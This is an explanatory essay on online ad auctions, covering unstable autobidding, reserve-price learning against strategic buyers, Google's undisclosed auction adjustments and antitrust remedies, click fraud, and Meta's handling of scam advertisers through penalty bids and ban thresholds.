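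Many advertisers now give their bidding software a target instead of a maximum bid, such as getting as much value as possible without spending more than that value. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of bidding can be unstable even in second-price auctions. Each bidder multiplies its valuations by a number $m$ to get its bids, raising $m$ when it has spent less than the value it received and lowering $m$ when it has spent more.

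In their smallest example, two bidders compete for two items. Each values its favourite at 2 and the other item at 1. If both use the same $m$, each wins its favourite and pays the other's bid for it, which is $m$. The multiplier then changes by the rule

$$m_{t+1}=m_t\,e^{\eta(2-m_t)},$$

where $\eta$ sets how strongly the bidders react. If $\eta$ is below 1, a multiplier that starts near 2 settles there, and each bidder pays exactly what its item is worth. If $\eta$ is about 1.1, the multiplier can alternate between 1 and 3. At 1 the bidders have money to spare, so they triple their bids. They then overspend and cut their bids to a third. At 1.5, the multiplier followed no regular pattern.

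These bidders cycle because they overshoot their target, whereas the sawtooth came from advertisers trying not to pay more than they had to. Slower adjustment would stop the cycling in this example. Anagnostides and colleagues also constructed more complicated markets in which bids can be chaotic even when they adjust continuously. These results come from mathematics and simulation, so they don't show how often real bidding software behaves this way.

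Unstable bidding can reduce the seller's average revenue, but not in every case. In the two-bidder example, average revenue was the same whether the bids settled, alternated or varied chaotically, because high and low payments cancelled out. In another example, with one automated bidder and a range of reserve prices, average revenue was about the same when the bids cycled as when they settled, but far lower when they became chaotic.

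## Ad systems that learn prices and click rates from bids and clicks

Overture's advertisers reacted to one another under a fixed payment rule. A seller can also use bids to change the rule, most simply by raising or lowering the reserve price. The seller can estimate from past bids what clicks are worth to advertisers and set the reserve based on that estimate.

### Yahoo's new reserve prices

Yahoo used trial and error to set a single reserve price for all keywords in its search ad auctions. The price was 1 cent in 1998, 5 cents in 2001 and 10 cents from 2003. *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions* (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2009) reports what happened when Yahoo set reserve prices using auction theory instead.

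Suppose there is only one bidder, whose value for a click is below $r$ with probability $F(r)$ and has density $f(r)$. A slightly higher reserve earns slightly more on every sale, and a sale happens with probability $1-F(r)$. But it also loses the whole price $r$ whenever the bidder's value falls between the old reserve and the new one. The two effects cancel out at

$$r^*=\frac{1-F(r^*)}{f(r^*)}.$$

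If values are spread evenly between 0 and $1, the best reserve is 50 cents. It stays the same for any number of bidders and slots, provided the bidders' values are independent and follow the same (reasonably regular) distribution. But the number of bidders and slots does affect how much the reserve matters. The table gives expected revenue with two bidders, for each click that the top slot receives.

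| Slots for sale | No reserve | Reserve of 50 cents |
|---|---|---|
| One | 33 cents | 42 cents |
| Two, the second with 70% as many clicks | 10 cents | 47.5 cents |

With two slots and no reserve price, both bidders are sure of at least the second slot for free, so they compete only for the extra 30% of clicks that the top slot gets. The reserve matters less with more bidders. With six, it adds less than a third of a percent to revenue from a single slot, but it still adds 45% when there are several slots.

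Yahoo recorded several weeks of bids to estimate the distribution of bidders' values for each of 461,648 keywords. It calculated the average number of bidders, the average bid and how much the bids varied. It left out the highest bid because the top bidder could have bid any higher amount with the same result. It then simulated auctions with different distributions until the simulations produced the same three figures. The estimated best reserve price was 20 cents for the median keyword, 9 cents or less for a tenth of keywords, and 72 cents or more for another tenth.

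Yahoo set new reserve prices for a randomly selected group of keywords and left the rest at 10 cents. It didn't have to move them all the way to the theoretical optimum. In a simulation of a keyword whose optimal reserve was 37 cents, raising the reserve halfway there from 10 cents brought almost the whole gain.

Revenue in the group with new reserves rose substantially compared with the control group. The increase was largest for keywords with many searches, few bidders or a high estimated reserve, as the theory predicts. A later field experiment, *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions*, found that reserves raised a large publisher's revenue by 35%. But that experiment compared them with a reserve of zero, while Yahoo's control group already had a reserve that the company had been adjusting for years.

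Advertisers bid separately on each keyword, so those in Yahoo's experiment could respond to a new reserve, and the comparison includes their responses during the experiment. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if Yahoo kept updating the reserves. The estimates used bids made when every keyword had the same reserve, regardless of what anyone bid. Once advertisers know that this month's bids determine next month's reserve, they have a reason to bid less.

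Reserve prices also remove data. Advertisers who valued a click at less than 10 cents never appeared in Yahoo's records, so the company had to estimate how many there were. With a reserve of 20 cents, the bids between 10 and 20 cents disappear too, which makes it harder to tell whether the reserve is too high. *Offline Learning of Reserve Prices from Censored Bids* (2026) deals with such incomplete records.

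### A buyer who refuses on purpose

Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, studied auctions with a single bidder, where reserve prices matter most. A fair number of auctions on ad exchanges have only one bidder because advertisers can choose exactly the page views they want. A second-price auction with one bidder is an offer at the reserve price, which the bidder accepts or refuses. The same advertiser may receive thousands of these offers a day.

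Suppose a seller tries to find out what a buyer will pay by offering an ad slot for $0.50, then asking $0.75 for the next one if the buyer accepts and $0.25 if the buyer refuses. A buyer who values each slot at $0.70 does better by refusing the first offer. If it accepts, it gains $0.20 and then finds the second slot too expensive. If it refuses, it gains nothing in the first round but $0.45 in the second.

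The buyer's patience determines how often this happens. If a gain in the second round counts half as much as one in the first, buyers who value the slot above $0.75 accept the first offer and everyone else refuses. If both rounds count equally, nobody with a value below $1 accepts. The table shows what the seller can expect to earn if values are spread evenly between $0 and $1.

| Buyer's behaviour | First round | Second round | Total |
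|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts any price below its value | 25 cents | 25 cents | 50 cents |
| Counts the second round half | 12.5 cents | 31.25 cents | 43.75 cents |
| Counts both rounds equally | 0 cents | 18.75 cents | 18.75 cents |

A seller that ignored the buyer's decisions and asked 50 cents both times would earn 50 cents in total from any of these buyers. (With more rounds, learning would pay off against a buyer who always accepted prices below its value, because the seller could get closer and closer to that value.)

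The refusals are a form of data poisoning. Each one makes the slot look less valuable to the seller, who can't detect the poisoning by looking for wrong labels because the buyer really did refuse.

Standard learning algorithms don't protect the seller. Most of them guarantee low regret, meaning that the seller earns almost as much as the best fixed price would have earned, given how the buyer behaved. If the buyer refuses everything above 2 cents, the best fixed price is 2 cents. The algorithm soon finds that price, and its regret is low even if the slot is worth 70 cents to the buyer.

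### What a patient buyer costs the seller

Amin and colleagues therefore compared the seller's revenue with what it would have earned if it had known the distribution of the buyer's values, posted the best fixed price $p^*$ and faced a truthful buyer. Over $T$ rounds, they define strategic regret as

$$T\,p^*\Pr(v\ge p^*)-\text{the seller's actual expected revenue}.$$

The seller announces its algorithm in advance, and the buyer chooses the best response to it. A gain in round $t$ is worth $\gamma_t$ times as much to the buyer as the same gain at the start, where $\gamma_t$ is at most 1 and never rises. The sum of these weights, $T_\gamma$, is the buyer's horizon, or roughly the number of rounds it cares about. The main theorem is that for every algorithm there is some distribution of values, between 0 and 1, for which

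$$\text{strategic regret}\ \ge\ \frac{T_\gamma}{12}.$$

If the buyer doesn't discount the future at all, $T_\gamma$ equals $T$. With values of up to $1, the seller then loses at least 8 cents per auction on average in the worst case, however long it has been learning.

The proof treats the whole sequence of auctions as a single sale. A buyer who values the slot at 70 cents can always behave like one who values it at 30 cents, so the algorithm must leave the 70-cent buyer at least as much profit as that imitation would bring. A seller that wants to sell to low-value buyers therefore has to leave some profit to high-value ones. Learning the distribution of values doesn't free the seller from this constraint. If the seller picks prices at random, the buyer has no reason to lie and the seller learns the distribution quickly, but once the seller uses it to set prices, the buyer has a reason to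 lie again.

The seller can do better if the buyer is less patient than the seller, which Amin and colleagues consider realistic. For example, an ad for shoes is worth most just after someone has looked at them, and an ad for a film is worth little once the film has left the cinemas. Amin and colleagues give two algorithms for this situation.

One method is for a buyer whose value never changes. The seller starts at the highest possible price, cuts it by a small fixed percentage after each refusal and keeps it the same after an acceptance. Over 10,000 rounds, the formula makes each cut about 1%. A buyer with a value of 70 cents holds out until the price is about 64 cents if its horizon is 10 rounds, and until about 35 cents if its horizon is 100 rounds.

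A horizon of 100 rounds is short for an advertiser on an exchange. An advertiser that sees 10,000 offers a day and values a gain next week half as much as a gain today has a horizon of about 101,000 rounds. Over a year of auctions, the formula would make the price cuts smaller, about 0.05% each, but this advertiser would still keep refusing until the price had fallen from $1 to about 1.3 cents. That would take roughly 8,300 refusals, which is less than a day of offers.

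The other algorithm allows the buyer's value to vary from round to round. It works in phases, each twice as long as the last. At the start of a phase, the seller tries every price on a list a fixed number of times, and for the rest of the phase it charges whichever price earned the most. The buyer's decisions in this later part don't affect any future price, so it has no reason to lie then. It may still lie during the trial, but a long trial discourages this because the buyer would have to give up many good purchases now to get lower prices later. But the seller earns less while trying bad prices, so it can't make the trial too long.

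The lower bound assumes the worst distribution of values and a buyer who calculates perfectly, so a real seller may lose less. It also assumes only one buyer.

### Prices that depend on other people's bids

When several advertisers compete, the seller can set each one's reserve from the others' bids. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh proposed this in a 2021 paper, *Incentive-Compatible Learning of Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*. An advertiser that bids low lowers its competitors' reserves but not its own, so it gains nothing by pretending that clicks are worth less to it. If all the bidders' values follow the same distribution, the seller's revenue eventually approaches what it would have been had the seller known the distribution from the start.

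The method needs other bidders similar to the one whose reserve price the seller is setting, and the auctions where reserves matter most may not have them. If A is the only shoe shop interested in a page view, the seller can only look at other companies' bids on other page views, and may learn little about A from them. Advertisers that act together could also lower one another's reserves.

*Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (2019) adapts algorithms designed for one strategic buyer to auctions with several. It assumes that each bidder's value stays the same. It also assumes that bidders discount the future, so it doesn't solve the problem of the perfectly patient buyer.

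*A Field Guide to Personalized Reserve Prices* (Paes Leme, Pál and Vassilvitskii, 2016) examines whether an auction with individual reserves should apply them before or after picking the highest bidder. Suppose A bids $10 and has a reserve of $12, while B bids $8 and has a reserve of $5. An auction with lazy reserves first picks the highest bidder, A, then finds that A has not met its reserve and sells nothing. An auction with eager reserves first removes A, then sells to B for $5. Lazy reserves are easy to optimise and test. Eager reserves fill slots that would otherwise stay empty, but the best set of them is very hard to compute. A simple test of eager reserves on live traffic also gives misleading results, partly because A's reserve affects whether B wins and what B pays, so the effect of changing several reserves together isn't the sum of the effects of changing each one alone.

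Advertisers' software also learns, and a seller could exploit that by changing the auction from round to round. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) looks for bidding algorithms that can't be exploited this way. Roughly, it calls an algorithm strategically robust if the seller can't earn more per round from bidders who use it than the best ordinary auction would bring.

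Some reactions help the seller. The publisher's experiment that found a 35% gain also found evidence that advertisers need their ads shown a minimum number of times to reach enough people. If a higher reserve price makes such an advertiser lose auctions, it may have to bid more.

### Google's unannounced price changes

Amin and colleagues assume that the seller tells buyers how it sets prices, but Google often did not. At the 2023 trial over Google's search monopoly, Jerry Dischler, a senior Google advertising executive, testified that the company had adjusted its search ad auctions in ways that could raise prices by about 5% for a typical advertiser and 10% for some searches. Google generally did not tell advertisers about these adjustments. In his 2024 ruling, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google kept such increases small so that advertisers would mistake them for normal price changes in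 the auction.

One of the adjustments, called squashing, changes the predicted click rates used in the auction. In the opening example of an ad auction, advertiser A has a predicted click rate of 5% and pays 36 cents a click to stay above B, which bids 60 cents and has a rate of 3%. If Google raises B's rate to 3.2% in the auction, A still wins but pays 38.4 cents, almost 7% more, even though no bid has changed and B's ad is no more likely to get a click. A sees only the higher price and can't tell whether it came from squashing or from a rival's higher bid.

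An advertiser that can't tell the two apart may bid less if clicks become too expensive, but it can't work out the best response to a rule it doesn't know about.

In a related allegation about display ads, Texas and other states say that Google's ad exchange began in 2015 to set reserve prices for each advertiser based on that advertiser's past bids, and that Google at first kept this secret. An advertiser who thought it was in an ordinary second-price auction would have bid the full amount the ad space was worth to it, which gave the exchange the information it used to raise that advertiser's price.

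In the federal search case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires Google to regularly tell the government and a technical committee about certain changes to its search ad auction. For each change, Google must either show that it has told the public or explain why it doesn't need to. The order aims to stop Google from raising prices by secretly fine-tuning the auction. Google doesn't have to report experiments, which usually run on a fraction of its traffic, but it must disclose any change that results from one. The government must still propose which changes count and how often Google should report them. The published descriptions must not reveal trade secrets.

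Almost a year after the judgment, Judge Mehta expressed concern that work on the remedies was dragging on (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). Both sides have appealed (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*), and the appeals court will hear arguments in January 2027 (Perlman, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

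The federal government also won a case over display ads in April 2025, when Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for ad exchanges and for the software publishers use to sell ad space. The remedies opinion, unsealed on September 16, 2026, does not make Google sell its exchange, though the Department of Justice (2026) called the result "substantial relief". According to National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*, Google must provide a data file for each ad it serves, showing the candidate prices, any adjustments and why the winning ad won. Publishers will also be able to get bids from Google's exchange, including losing ones, and to set different reserve prices on different exchanges, which Google's rules had prevented.

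This will make it easier to check how Google sets prices. It also gives publishers better data for learning their own reserve prices, so advertisers may have more reason to hide what an ad is worth to them.

None of this is in force yet. The two sides filed competing drafts of the final judgment in early October, and the judge has no deadline for signing one, according to AdExchanger's *Google And The DOJ Filed Their Proposed Final Judgments*. The judgment will take effect 60 days after she signs it. In mid-November, the parties were still working through the details, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*. Google has said it will appeal. During the appeal, it wants to pause a private lawsuit in New York that is due for trial in April (Perlman, 2026, *Google Will Seek To Pause Ad Tech Case For DOJ Appeal*).

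### Fake clicks

When someone clicks on a search ad, the advertiser pays, and the ad system uses the click to predict how often people will click on that ad in future. A fake click can therefore cost the advertiser money and distort later auctions.

Publishers and rival advertisers both have reasons to produce fake clicks. A publisher receives part of the price of each click on the ads it shows, so it can earn money by clicking on them itself or by paying someone with a network of infected computers to do it. An advertiser may want to use up a competitor's budget. If the competitor pays $2 a click and has a limit of $100 a day, 50 fake clicks will remove its ads until the next day.

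A rival can also harm an advertiser without clicking. Suppose advertiser A's predicted click rate of 5% in the squashing example is its average from 50 clicks in 1,000 showings. If a rival runs 250 searches that display A's ad and never clicks on it, the average falls to 4%. At A's bid of 40 cents, the ad is then worth 1.6 cents per showing and loses the top position to B's, which is worth 1.8 cents. The rival pays no advertising fees and leaves no suspicious clicks to investigate.

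Platforms remove what they call invalid clicks in two stages. Automatic filters discard some, such as repeated clicks from one address or clicks from known bots, before the advertiser pays. The platform finds others through later analysis, sometimes after a complaint, and credits the advertiser's account. It also has to remove these clicks from its training data to repair its predictions, which a refund leaves unchanged.

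Advertisers have long doubted whether platforms try hard enough to filter out fake clicks, because a platform earns money from every fake click it charges for. Google settled a class action over such charges in 2006. As part of the settlement, Alexander Tuzhilin, a professor at New York University, examined Google's filters and concluded that its efforts were reasonable. His report also showed how much the charges depend on which clicks Google defines as invalid. Until March 2005, Google charged for both clicks when someone double-clicked on an ad.

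The platform has some reason to remove fake clicks. If a real click is worth $1 to advertisers and a fifth of clicks are fake, the average click is worth 80 cents. Advertisers who track their sales will lower their bids to match, and the platform will lose much of what it gained by charging for fake clicks. This incentive is weaker when fraud affects some advertisers much more than others. A small shop whose rival clicks on its ads for a week may never find out why it sold so little, and its losses are too small to affect the platform's revenue. Advertisers also can't easily check the filters, because publishing the rules would show fraudsters how to avoid them.

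Some fraud uses clicks by real people, which are much harder to filter. In November 2011, US prosecutors charged six Estonians and a Russian over malware called DNSChanger, which had infected more than four million computers in over 100 countries. It changed the settings computers use to find websites. When the owner clicked on a search result, the browser could open a different site, whose operator paid the group for the visit. The malware also replaced ads on web pages with others that earned the group money. Prosecutors said the group made at least $14 million. The group's leader, Vladimir Tsastsin, pleaded guilty and was sentenced in 2016 to more than seven years in prison.

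Platforms can't easily measure how much fraud gets past their filters, because they count the fraud they miss as genuine clicks. In *Characterizing Large-Scale Click Fraud in ZeroAccess*, Pearce, Dave and colleagues (2014) studied one network of infected computers by identifying publishers whose clicks dropped suddenly when Microsoft disrupted it in December 2013. From these publishers' accounts, they estimated that the network had been costing advertisers on the order of $100,000 a day. They warned that it was difficult to extrapolate from the one ad network whose data they had.

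In a more recent outside check, Adalytics, a company that studies online advertising, reported in March 2025 that ads were regularly shown to bots, even when advertisers had paid for a service to filter them out. Some of these bots openly identified themselves as bots. Filtering companies disputed the conclusions, in part because they remove some bot traffic from the count after an ad has appeared. The study looked at ads shown rather than clicks, so it doesn't measure what share of paid clicks is fake.

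### What an experiment on ad placement misses

Even if every click is genuine, the data can mislead an operator who wants to change the system. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) examines how to predict the effects of such a change, using the ad system of Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

One possible change is to make it easier for ads to appear above the search results, where people click on them more. We can't simply use old records to predict the effect, because the ads that appeared above the results were mostly those the system had predicted would do well. Their high click rates reflect the ads as well as the position.

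The usual solution is an experiment, in which the new rule applies to a random share of searches. Bottou and colleagues also show how to get more out of the same data. The system varies a setting slightly at random and records the value it used each time. To estimate what would have happened under another mix of values, the analyst gives each search $i$ the weight

$$w_i=\frac{P^*(\theta_i)}{P(\theta_i)},$$

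where $P(\theta_i)$ is how often the system actually used the value $\theta_i$ and $P^*(\theta_i)$ is how often the proposed version would use it. If the system used a low threshold on 10% of searches and the new version would use it on half of them, each of those searches counts five times. The method can't say anything about settings that the system never tried, and it becomes unreliable for those it tried only rarely.

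Both methods measure how users react, since users who see a different page immediately click differently, but they miss most of the reaction by advertisers. Suppose an experiment covers 1% of searches and makes clicks 10% more expensive there. An advertiser's average price rises by only 0.1%, which it is unlikely to notice. Even if it noticed and lowered its bid, the same bid applies inside and outside the experiment, so revenue would fall in both groups and the comparison would hardly change. When the operator extends the change to everyone, prices rise by the full 10% and advertisers start to adjust. Yahoo's reserve price experiment avoided much of this problem by assigning whole keywords to each group, since advertisers could set a separate bid for each keyword, but it is harder to separate the groups this way when a change affects the whole system.

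Bottou and colleagues propose to calculate the reaction by assuming that each advertiser has already found its best bid. At that bid, one more click costs as much as it is worth to the advertiser, because otherwise the advertiser would gain by bidding more or less. Suppose a slightly higher bid would bring ten more clicks a day for another $8. A click must then be worth about 80 cents. If the new placement rule raises the cost of those extra clicks to 90 cents each, the advertiser will lower its bid until an extra click costs 80 cents again.

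Each advertiser's new bid also changes what the others pay, so the calculation has to solve for all the bids together. For a small change in a setting $\theta$, the effect on revenue $R$ is then

$$\frac{dR}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial R}{\partial\theta}+\sum_a\frac{\partial R}{\partial b_a}\,\frac{db_a}{d\theta},$$

where $b_a$ is the bid of advertiser $a$. The experiment measures the first term, and the sum is the part it misses. If an experiment shows a gain of 3%, but advertisers then cut their bids by 4% and each 1% cut costs half a percent of revenue, the lasting gain is only 1%. The operator can estimate how clicks and payments respond to bids from the same kind of small random variation that it uses to study its own settings.

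The result holds for small changes and for advertisers whose bids have settled at the best level, but many advertisers' bids may not have settled. Overture's advertisers kept outbidding one another and then dropping back, and at most points in such a cycle little can be inferred from a bid about what a click is worth. An advertiser may also react by moving its budget to another search engine, and the first engine can't learn from its own data what results the advertiser would get there.

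## Scam advertisers and Meta's ad system

An advertiser that runs scams is both a bidder and an attacker. It pays for its ads like any other customer, so the platform makes money from it, but it also has to evade the platform's fraud detection, as a spammer evades a filter. At Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, the two roles are linked because an advertiser that looks fraudulent may have to pay more for its ads.

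Most of what outsiders know about scam advertisers and Meta's ad system comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters reporters Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham described in November and December 2025. Their work won a Pulitzer Prize, and The Pulitzer Prizes has republished the articles. Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety teams wrote the documents between 2021 and 2025, according to the first article, which Gulf Times reprinted as *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the documents "present a selective view" of the company's work against fraud.

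### How many scam ads Meta shows

In December 2024, Meta's staff estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. Another estimate from late 2024 put the revenue from these ads at about $7 billion a year. If both are right, Meta earned about $1.28 per thousand showings. At that price, a scam can be profitable even if almost nobody falls for it. If one in 500,000 showings brings in $1,000 from a victim, the ads cost $640 and the scammer keeps $360.

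Meta also projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Stone called this estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it counted many legitimate ads, but he didn't give a better one. The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads* (2026) reports that Rima Amin, a security policy manager at Meta, said at a London conference in early 2026 that "real scams" might have made up 3% to 4% of 2024 revenue, which would be roughly $5 billion to $7 billion.

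Outsiders can't check either estimate, but the two conflict less than they seem to. The 10% figure included illegal gambling and other banned goods as well as scams, and Amin said it also included ads that were merely suspicious. Her figure covers only scams and is close to the $7 billion that staff had attributed to the higher-risk ads.

Stone also said in November 2025 that user reports of scam ads on Meta's platforms had fallen by 58% in 18 months. This could mean that there were fewer scams, but people may also stop reporting if nothing happens when they do. In 2023, Meta's staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of the roughly 100,000 valid scam reports that users filed each week. Those reports concerned scam messages, so they are only indirect evidence about ads. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* also questions how much a fall in reports means when Meta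 fails to act on so many valid ones.

Meta also says it removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. This percentage covers only the ads Meta removed, so it doesn't measure how many scam ads Meta missed.

### What a 95% threshold implies

Meta bans an advertiser only if its automated systems are at least 95% certain that the advertiser is committing fraud, Reuters reported. By the rule for spam filters, where blocking is worthwhile once the odds of harm exceed the ratio of the two costs, this threshold implies

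$$\frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FN}}=\frac{0.95}{0.05}=19.$$

Meta therefore acts as if wrongly banning an honest advertiser were 19 times as bad as missing a fraudulent one. Meta may not have chosen this ratio deliberately, but it follows from the threshold if the predictions are accurate. If 100 advertisers each had a 90% chance of being fraudulent, about 90 would be frauds, but Meta would ban none of the 100 because 90% is below its threshold.

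A high threshold is reasonable for a spam filter because the same person would lose a real email or have to read the extra spam. At Meta, the two errors hurt different people. A wrongful ban harms an honest business, and Meta loses a customer. A missed fraud mostly harms users, while Meta keeps the scammer's ad payments.

If a wrongful ban cost an honest business $1,000 and a missed fraud cost users $5,000, Meta would minimise the total loss by banning every advertiser with more than a 17% chance of being fraudulent. But about five in six of the advertisers just above that threshold would be honest. The best threshold depends heavily on how much damage a typical scammer does before Meta stops them and how easily an honest business can get a wrongful ban reversed.

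Other limits weakened enforcement further. According to a 2024 document, Meta would block a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times. Some large advertisers could collect more than 500 such strikes and stay on the platform. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said this was a projection, not a hard limit. Meta was earning about $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that it considered legally risky, so the team could have removed less than 4% of that revenue before reaching the limit. Revenue lost by mistakenly blocking honest ads also counted towards the limit.

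### Penalty bids

Before each ad auction, Meta's systems estimate the chance that an advertiser is committing fraud. Since 2024, Meta has charged likely scammers more to win if they fall below the 95% threshold for a ban. It calls this practice "penalty bids".

Meta's formula is not public, but a simple auction shows how such a penalty can work. Suppose an ad slot is worth $10 to a suspected scammer, who bids that amount, and Meta counts the bid at 70%, or $7. The scammer has one honest rival, and the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won.

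| Rival's bid | Without a penalty | With a penalty | Change in Meta's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | Suspect wins and pays $8 | Rival wins and pays $7 | −$1.00 |
| $6 | Suspect wins and pays $6 | Suspect wins and pays $8.57 | +$2.57 |

The suspect pays $8.57 in the second case because 70% of $8.57 is $6. The penalty therefore keeps some scam ads off the page and makes the others more profitable for Meta. If the rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $10, the suspect wins 30% fewer auctions, while Meta's average revenue rises from $5 to $5.60.

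Stone said tests in the months after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. These results may differ from the example because some suspected scam advertisers bought fewer ads or left, which the example doesn't include.

The suspect gains nothing by bidding more. To beat a rival's $8 bid, it would have to bid above $11.43 and would pay $11.43 for a slot worth $10. It does better by looking less suspicious. In the example with evenly spread rival bids, the suspect makes an average of $5 per auction without the penalty and $3.50 with it, so it would pay up to $1.50 per auction for a disguise that makes Meta count its bids in full, such as a more respectable website or an account with a clean record. Dalvi's spammer makes the same calculation before adding words to a message.

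One argument for penalty bids is that they make mistakes less harmful. An honest advertiser that Meta wrongly suspects pays $8.57 instead of $6, which is unfair but much better than a ban, so Meta can act on weaker evidence. One objection is that Meta can earn more from an ad because it suspects fraud. In 2024, Meta found that more than half of the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules against deceptive practices. Meta kept the company as a customer and charged it more, though it later cut ties. Reuters found that the address of the company's headquarters did not exist.

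The County of Santa Clara's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law*, a lawsuit filed in May 2026, alleges that scammers who pay penalty bids drive up prices for honest advertisers and take their place on the page. Whether this is true depends on what the penalty is compared with. In the first row of the table, the honest rival wins a slot that it would have lost without the penalty. But if Meta had banned the suspect, the rival would have had no competition and could have paid much less than $7.

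*Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Otey and colleagues, 2011) describes another way to deal with uncertain cases, which Google used to find and block harmful ads. Because the team considered both blocking a legitimate ad and missing a harmful one to be serious errors, they combined automatic decisions with a second tier in which software and people worked together. Harmful ads were rare, so much of the difficulty was in deciding how to use the experts' limited time. The team also assessed the system's performance independently.

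Human review costs more than changing a price, but it gives Meta a new label to learn from. Meta can't learn from a penalty bid whether an advertiser was a fraud, because one that stops buying ads may have been a scammer whose profits disappeared or an honest shop that could no longer afford them.

The 2011 paper is Google's own account of its methods, while the evidence on Meta comes from leaked documents, so the two don't show which company blocks more fraud. Some of Meta's research suggests that Google does. In April 2025, after reading online forums where fraudsters discuss their work, Meta's staff concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta than on Google. Google removed 415 million scam ads in 2024, according to Platformer, but a platform can remove more ads just because scammers submit more.

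### More scam ads for people who click

Meta's system is designed to show people ads that match their interests, which it infers partly from what they click on. Its staff noted that users who click on a scam ad are therefore likely to see more scam ads. The extra ads bring extra clicks, which in turn lead the system to show those users even more scam ads.

These clicks come from real people who were interested in the ad, so filters that remove fake clicks would not catch them. The clicks can also outweigh a penalty by raising the predicted chance of another click. Suppose Meta multiplies each bid by that chance, as in the opening example of an ad auction, and the chance is 1% for most users but 3% for someone who has clicked on similar scams before. A scammer's bid then counts three times as much for that person. Even if Meta cuts the bid by 30%, it still counts 2.1 times as much as an unpenalized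 bid of the same size does for most users. The penalty would therefore give the least protection to the people who seem most likely to fall for the scam.

An operator could weaken this loop by deleting a scam ad's clicks from its records of users' interests when it removes the ad. That would not help with scams it never identifies. If an advertiser that is 90% likely to be fraudulent stays on the platform, a click on its ad looks like any other sign of interest.

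### Banned advertisers who come back

To buy most ads on Meta, an advertiser needs only a user account, which it can open with an email address or phone number and a name and birthdate of its choice. An advertiser that Meta bans can open another account. In 2022, Meta's staff calculated that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illegal goods or poor-quality products. According to Stone, Meta regularly shuts down such accounts, sometimes on the day they open.

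New accounts also make a high threshold harder to reach, because the evidence against the old account may not carry over. Suppose Meta gives each new account even odds of being fraudulent, and each user complaint doubles those odds. If Meta bans an account only when the odds exceed 19 to 1, a ban takes five complaints. When the scammer returns under a new name, Meta needs another five, and each may come from someone who has already lost money.

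Scammers also look for accounts that Meta treats more leniently. Meta sells most of its ads in China through 11 large agencies, which aim the ads at customers abroad because China blocks Facebook and Instagram. When Meta's systems flag an ad from one of these agencies, the ad keeps running until a person reviews it, which can take days. Staff noted that this gave scammers enough time to reach huge numbers of people. One agency advertised that its accounts had an 80% lower chance of suspension.

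Horwitz tested how easily he could rent such an account. He told three smaller agencies that he wanted to run ads that broke Meta's rules, and all three accepted him for a slightly higher commission and a sign-up fee of $30 or less. His ads offered a return of 10% a week, or more than 14,000% a year. They reached more than 20,000 users and drew dozens of inquiries. He told the people who responded that he was a reporter. In an earlier test without a protected account, Meta had shut down flagged ads immediately.

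Scammers responded quickly when Meta changed its enforcement in China. In 2024, about 19% of Meta's advertising revenue from China came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team cut this to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team and again allowed new agencies to join, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. According to one of the documents, the team had to pause its work after Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, became involved. Stone said that the team had always been temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

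Closing the team may not have caused all of the increase to 16%, since Meta changed several things at once. But the increase suggests the scammers had not given up for good. In May 2025, staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month. They proposed closing a small group responsible for $2.8 million, and expected even that revenue to return because advertisers could move to accounts that were still open. Stone said these numbers were not final and that Meta removed many dozens of accounts.

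Meta also began to pay agencies a lower commission if they brought in too many bad ads. This gives an agency a reason to turn scammers away only if it loses more in commission than it earns from them. Reuters found that many agencies did not seem to change their behaviour.

The wording of Meta's rules also influences scammers. In the fall of 2024, Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff decided that only 23% broke its rules. The other 77% violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". These included offers of 80% off a designer brand and ads for fake concert tickets. An advertiser who learns what the rules don't prohibit can run a scam that even a perfectly accurate detector would allow, because the detector enforces the rules as written.

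### What identity checks change

Checking who an advertiser is makes it more expensive to come back after a ban. Suppose a scammer makes $g$ dollars a day after paying for ads, Meta bans the account after $D$ days, and a new account costs $k$ dollars. The profit from each account is

$$gD-k.$$

A scammer who pays $30 for an account, makes a daily profit of $200 and is banned after five days earns $970 and starts again. Banning the account after two days cuts this to $370, which is still a good return. If identity checks force the scammer to use a stolen or borrowed identity, and an account then costs $500, the scammer earns $500 when the ban comes after five days but loses $100 when it comes after two. Identity checks therefore make fast detection more effective, because a quick ban can then leave the scammer with a loss.

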